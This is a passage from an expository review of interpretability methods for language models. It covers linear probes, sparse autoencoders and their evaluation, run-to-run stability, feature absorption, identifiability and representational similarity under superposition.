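A linear probe is a linear decoder trained to predict labels for a property chosen in advance, such as "is in French", from the model's activations h. The objection to the decoder's dictum applies here too, since a probe can succeed on a property that the model never uses. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input can be read linearly even from networks with random weights. A neuron that detects a property may also matter little to the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found single neurons that detect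 French text. Switching one off raised the prediction error by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns directions from the activations without any labels. It computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c,

where z is a list many times longer than h. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D, which has length one, is that latent's direction. Together the columns form a dictionary. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to reduce the average of

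‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalises latent activity, so only a few latents are active on any input. Unlike sparse optimisation, the autoencoder must also learn the directions, and it finds the active latents in one step.

The penalty lowers the recorded strengths of features. Suppose an activation is a single feature of strength x along one latent's direction. The best value for the latent is then x − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9 for a feature of strength 1 and zero for any feature weaker than 0.1. Newer designs limit activity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

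In artificial data, a feature counts as recovered if some latent's direction nearly matches the true one. No true directions are available for a language model, so researchers use substitutes. In one common test, a second language model writes a short description of the texts that activate a latent, and a third uses that description to predict which other texts will activate it. A high score means that people can describe the latent, which is weaker than showing that the original model uses it as a unit.

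### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features by the evidence they need.

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder from a stated class recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature directions themselves, apart from their order, sign and scale |
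| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

The levels are not a strict ladder, since a model can behave the same with reconstructed activations even if the dictionary's directions are wrong.

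An experiment by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) illustrates a claim at the second level. They used a network trained only on written records of chess moves, which has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves. Linear probes on its activations classified properties of the board with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Single latents from the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 on the same properties, and those from autoencoders trained on the same kind of network with random weights scored 0.11. The trained network therefore carries information about the board in a linearly accessible form, and single latents capture only part of it. However, some of this information can be recovered without a model of the board. Probes on the random network scored 0.89 for the right to castle, which correlates with the number of moves played.

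For the fifth level, Chanin and colleagues (2025) studied how Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B identifies the first letter of a word. They found a latent that responds to the word "short" and set it to zero while the model processed that word. The model's score for S, minus its average score for the wrong letters, fell by more than 6. Because the scores are logarithmic, this cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by a factor of more than 400. No other latent changed the score difference by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent's direction along a probe for "begins with S". This is good evidence that the model used that part of the direction to identify the first letter, but it covers only one latent and one task.

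### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether high scores show that a dictionary has found real features. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent's direction. (The cosine of two directions is their overlap when both have length one.) When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs explained 71 per cent of the variance,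 but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones.

This test is hard because k ln(M/k), in the notation of compressed sensing, is about 102, so 100 dimensions leave little margin for recovering the feature values even when the directions are known. But TopK's success shows that the data were enough to determine the directions when features were equally common. The other designs explained most of the variance using the wrong directions.

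Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One control fixed the latents' directions at their random starting values, and a second let each direction move but kept its cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or more. With 160 latents active, the second control explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for full training. Descriptions of its latents predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. The causal editing test measures whether one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, can be changed without disturbing other facts. The second control scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72.

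A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still learn a good deal. It can be 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. If a feature lies along u, the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, far more than random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have by chance. When the directions were fixed at their random starts, the explained variance fell to 58 per cent and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, these directions did as well as trained ones at detecting a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from a single latent. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept.

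The random controls also keep some trained parts, including the weights that determine when each latent is active. Some tests do distinguish these controls from trained dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues on how GPT-2 small, an early language model, identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Editing a few latents controlled the model's answer markedly less well with random directions than with trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

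### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If a dictionary lists the model's own features, training a second one from a different random start should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by pairing up the latents of such dictionaries. They counted a latent as shared if its direction and the weights that activate it each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's. For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents shared 42 per cent of them. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one dictionary's latents appeared in no other, and many of these had clear descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations but not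 a complete list of the features the model uses.

Dictionaries from autoencoders trained with the activity penalty agreed with each other more than those from TopK autoencoders, and smaller dictionaries agreed more than larger ones. In a separate study by Leask and colleagues, 94 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in a second run.

The latents that fail to reappear also seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent's direction reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to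 surface details. About 39 per cent of their descriptions mentioned substrings, or parts of words, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from different runs lie largely in the same region of activation space. They suggest that the runs often describe this region with different axes, much as one map might use north and east and another north-east and north-west. But the region's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the whole layer's, compared with 80 per cent for the stable latents, so knowing that a feature lies in it narrows down its identity only a little.

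*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method that makes dictionaries from different runs agree more, for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. Agreement isn't enough to show that a dictionary is right, though, because two dictionaries that start with the same directions agree perfectly before any training. Another design, the archetypal autoencoder, had seemed unusually stable, but *Aligned Training* attributes this to the runs sharing their starting values.

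### Split and missing features

The training objective can also favour a wrong list of features. Makelov and colleagues generated data from just two clusters of points and compared the best dictionary of two latents with a randomly constructed one of 1,000. The larger dictionary had the lower total loss from error and activity for a wide range of penalties. A wider dictionary may therefore split one feature into many narrower ones because this reduces the loss, even if the data contain no finer distinctions.

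The activity penalty can also stop a latent from responding where it should. Suppose one direction stands for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for "is the word *short*". An accurate dictionary has two latents active on "short", each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs "short" perfectly at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The training loss is therefore lower for a dictionary in which the "begins with S" latent responds to other S-words but not to "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

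The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words that begin with S did not activate on "short", and an intervention showed that the "short" latent supplied the first-letter information instead. Average absorption rates varied between dictionaries and reached about 35 per cent. One remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own. On the same model, it reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 while explaining two percentage points less of the variance. But it does so by imposing a hierarchy from general to specific latents, which the model may not have.

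### What dictionaries leave out

Dictionaries also leave part of the activations unexplained. Engels and colleagues fitted a formula to dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The formula predicts that a dictionary of 131,000 latents leaves about 25 per cent of the variance unexplained, one of a million leaves 22 per cent, and no dictionary gets below 18.6 per cent. The last figure is extrapolated from one training method, so it doesn't show that the remainder can't be recovered. A linear map from the activations can predict part of the remainder, so it isn't pure noise.

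A component's share of variance is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the direction of activation that makes the model more likely to produce that word. Sparse combinations of these directions accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the activations collected for various concepts. When they swapped this component for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped everything else. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

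The size of the unexplained remainder therefore may not reflect its importance. Marks and colleagues tested its importance by building a simplified version of a model out of latents, with the reconstruction errors kept as separate parts. Removing the errors from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted its performance. An account of the computation that depends on these errors falls short of the sixth level, because nobody has interpreted what they contribute.

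### When the data determine the directions

Identifiability concerns whether activations can reveal a unique set of directions. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines results from several fields into three steps. First, identifiability theory shows that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features up to linear mixing, so the activations are weighted sums of the features with unknown weights. Second, compressed sensing provides guarantees for separating the features by sparse coding. Third, tests based on behavioural tasks check whether the separated features match concepts that people understand.

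Sparsity helps with the second step because it makes some axes stand out. If two features are rarely active together, most activations lie along one of two lines, which a method can find. But if both features are always active and vary independently with the same Gaussian spread, the activations form a round cloud in which every pair of perpendicular axes describes the data equally well. This could be one reason some dictionaries describe the same region with different axes.

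The results behind the first two steps can't yet be combined for superposition. As Klindt and colleagues note, the theorem behind the first step assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are features, which superposition rules out. Compressed sensing doesn't need that assumption, but its guarantees usually assume the directions are known. Cui and colleagues theoretically analyzed autoencoders that learn the directions, and found that the best solutions match the true features only when activity is very sparse. No theorem yet shows that a dictionary trained on a language model must find the model's features.

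### Same features, low similarity

Researchers also compare networks without naming any features. In representational similarity analysis, they calculate how alike one network's responses are for every pair of inputs, do the same for a second network, and correlate the two sets of numbers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* shows that such a score depends on how the features overlap as well as on which features the networks have. If two networks store the same M features along independent random directions in N dimensions, the expected score is about

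N / (N + M + 1).

If they share only some of their features, this is multiplied by the fraction they share. The table applies the formula to networks with 10,000 features each.

| Features in common | Dimensions in each network | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| All | 5,000 | 0.33 |
| Half | 5,000 | 0.17 |

The two smaller networks have identical features but score lower than the two larger networks, which share only half of theirs. Another common measure, linear centred kernel alignment, has the same expected value, and linear regression from one network to the other behaves similarly. Networks trained in similar ways may have feature directions that are more alike than random ones, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

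A low score therefore doesn't show that two networks carry different information. In simulations where autoencoders had learned to recover the known features, the recovered features of one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly, as long as there were enough dimensions for sparse recovery. Autoencoders trained without the known features restored part of the similarity. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2026) reports similar gains between vision networks, and between vision networks and brains. One would expect these gains if superposition hides shared features. But a dictionary also gives a regression many more variables, so a dictionary of random directions would be a useful control here too.

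### Does strength track a degree?

Activations carry graded information, since a probe's reading can make it more or less probable that a text is in French. It is less clear whether the strength of a single latent measures the degree of something, and the usual tests don't settle this. For example, when Korznikov and colleagues tested descriptions of latents, they included texts that activated each latent at different strengths, but predicted only whether a text would activate it at all. A latent could get a perfect score even if its strength varied at random whenever it was active.

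An intermediate activation can also have more than one explanation. If a latent for French is active at half its usual strength, the text may be half in French, or it may be a short phrase that is equally likely to be French or Italian. Interference from other features could produce the same value. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need texts labelled by degree, such as passages with different proportions of French, as well as ambiguous texts.

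The graded responses with the best evidence look more like the tuning curves of neurons than like measurements of an amount. In dictionaries trained on Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found latents that each respond to part of a range of values. For calendar years, some responded most to a particular decade and others to a particular final digit. The strength of the response depends on how close the year is to the latent's preferred value, so it carries information about the year. As with a neuron, a middling response could come from a year on either side of the peak, and telling which requires other latents.

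The autoencoder also affects the measured feature strengths. The activity penalty lowers them all and removes the weakest. In a TopK autoencoder, a weak latent may be kept on one input and set to zero on another because more of the other latents are active there, even if the feature is equally strong in both. A zero therefore doesn't show that the feature is absent.

### Is there a fact about which feature it is?

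A model may have a definite set of features even though the dictionaries differ. Korznikov and colleagues chose the features in their artificial data, and most of the autoencoders still failed to recover them. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many solutions in which training can get stuck, and training that gets stuck can miss features that exist. If the activations form a round cloud, though, better training won't help, because no particular axes stand out in the data. The activations alone can then determine at most the region the features span.

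Interventions add to the evidence from activations alone, because later layers may respond to a change along one axis and ignore a change along another. For example, the "short" latent represents a word if we judge by the texts that activate it, but at least partly represents "begins with S" if we judge by its effect on spelling. These interpretations are compatible, since the word begins with S.

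The "begins with S" latent is harder to interpret. On a strongest-dependence theory, its content would be "begins with S but isn't *short*", and it would be correct for the latent to be inactive on "short". If its content is simply "begins with S", the inactivity is an error. The model's behaviour can't show which interpretation is right, because the autoencoder is not part of the model, and later layers use the activations themselves rather than the latents. Those activations still carried the information about the first letter when the latent was inactive. The gap is therefore in the dictionary, and it is no reason to think that the model has a concept of S-words that excludes "short".

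A better question is what a direction in the activations stands for, and the spelling experiment partly answers it. In the spelling task, the part of the "short" latent's direction that lies along the probe stands for the first letter. Other computations in Gemma-2-2B may use the same direction for other purposes. To find out whether this direction stands for the first letter throughout the model, researchers would have to change it during other tasks and check whether the effects still depend on the letter S.
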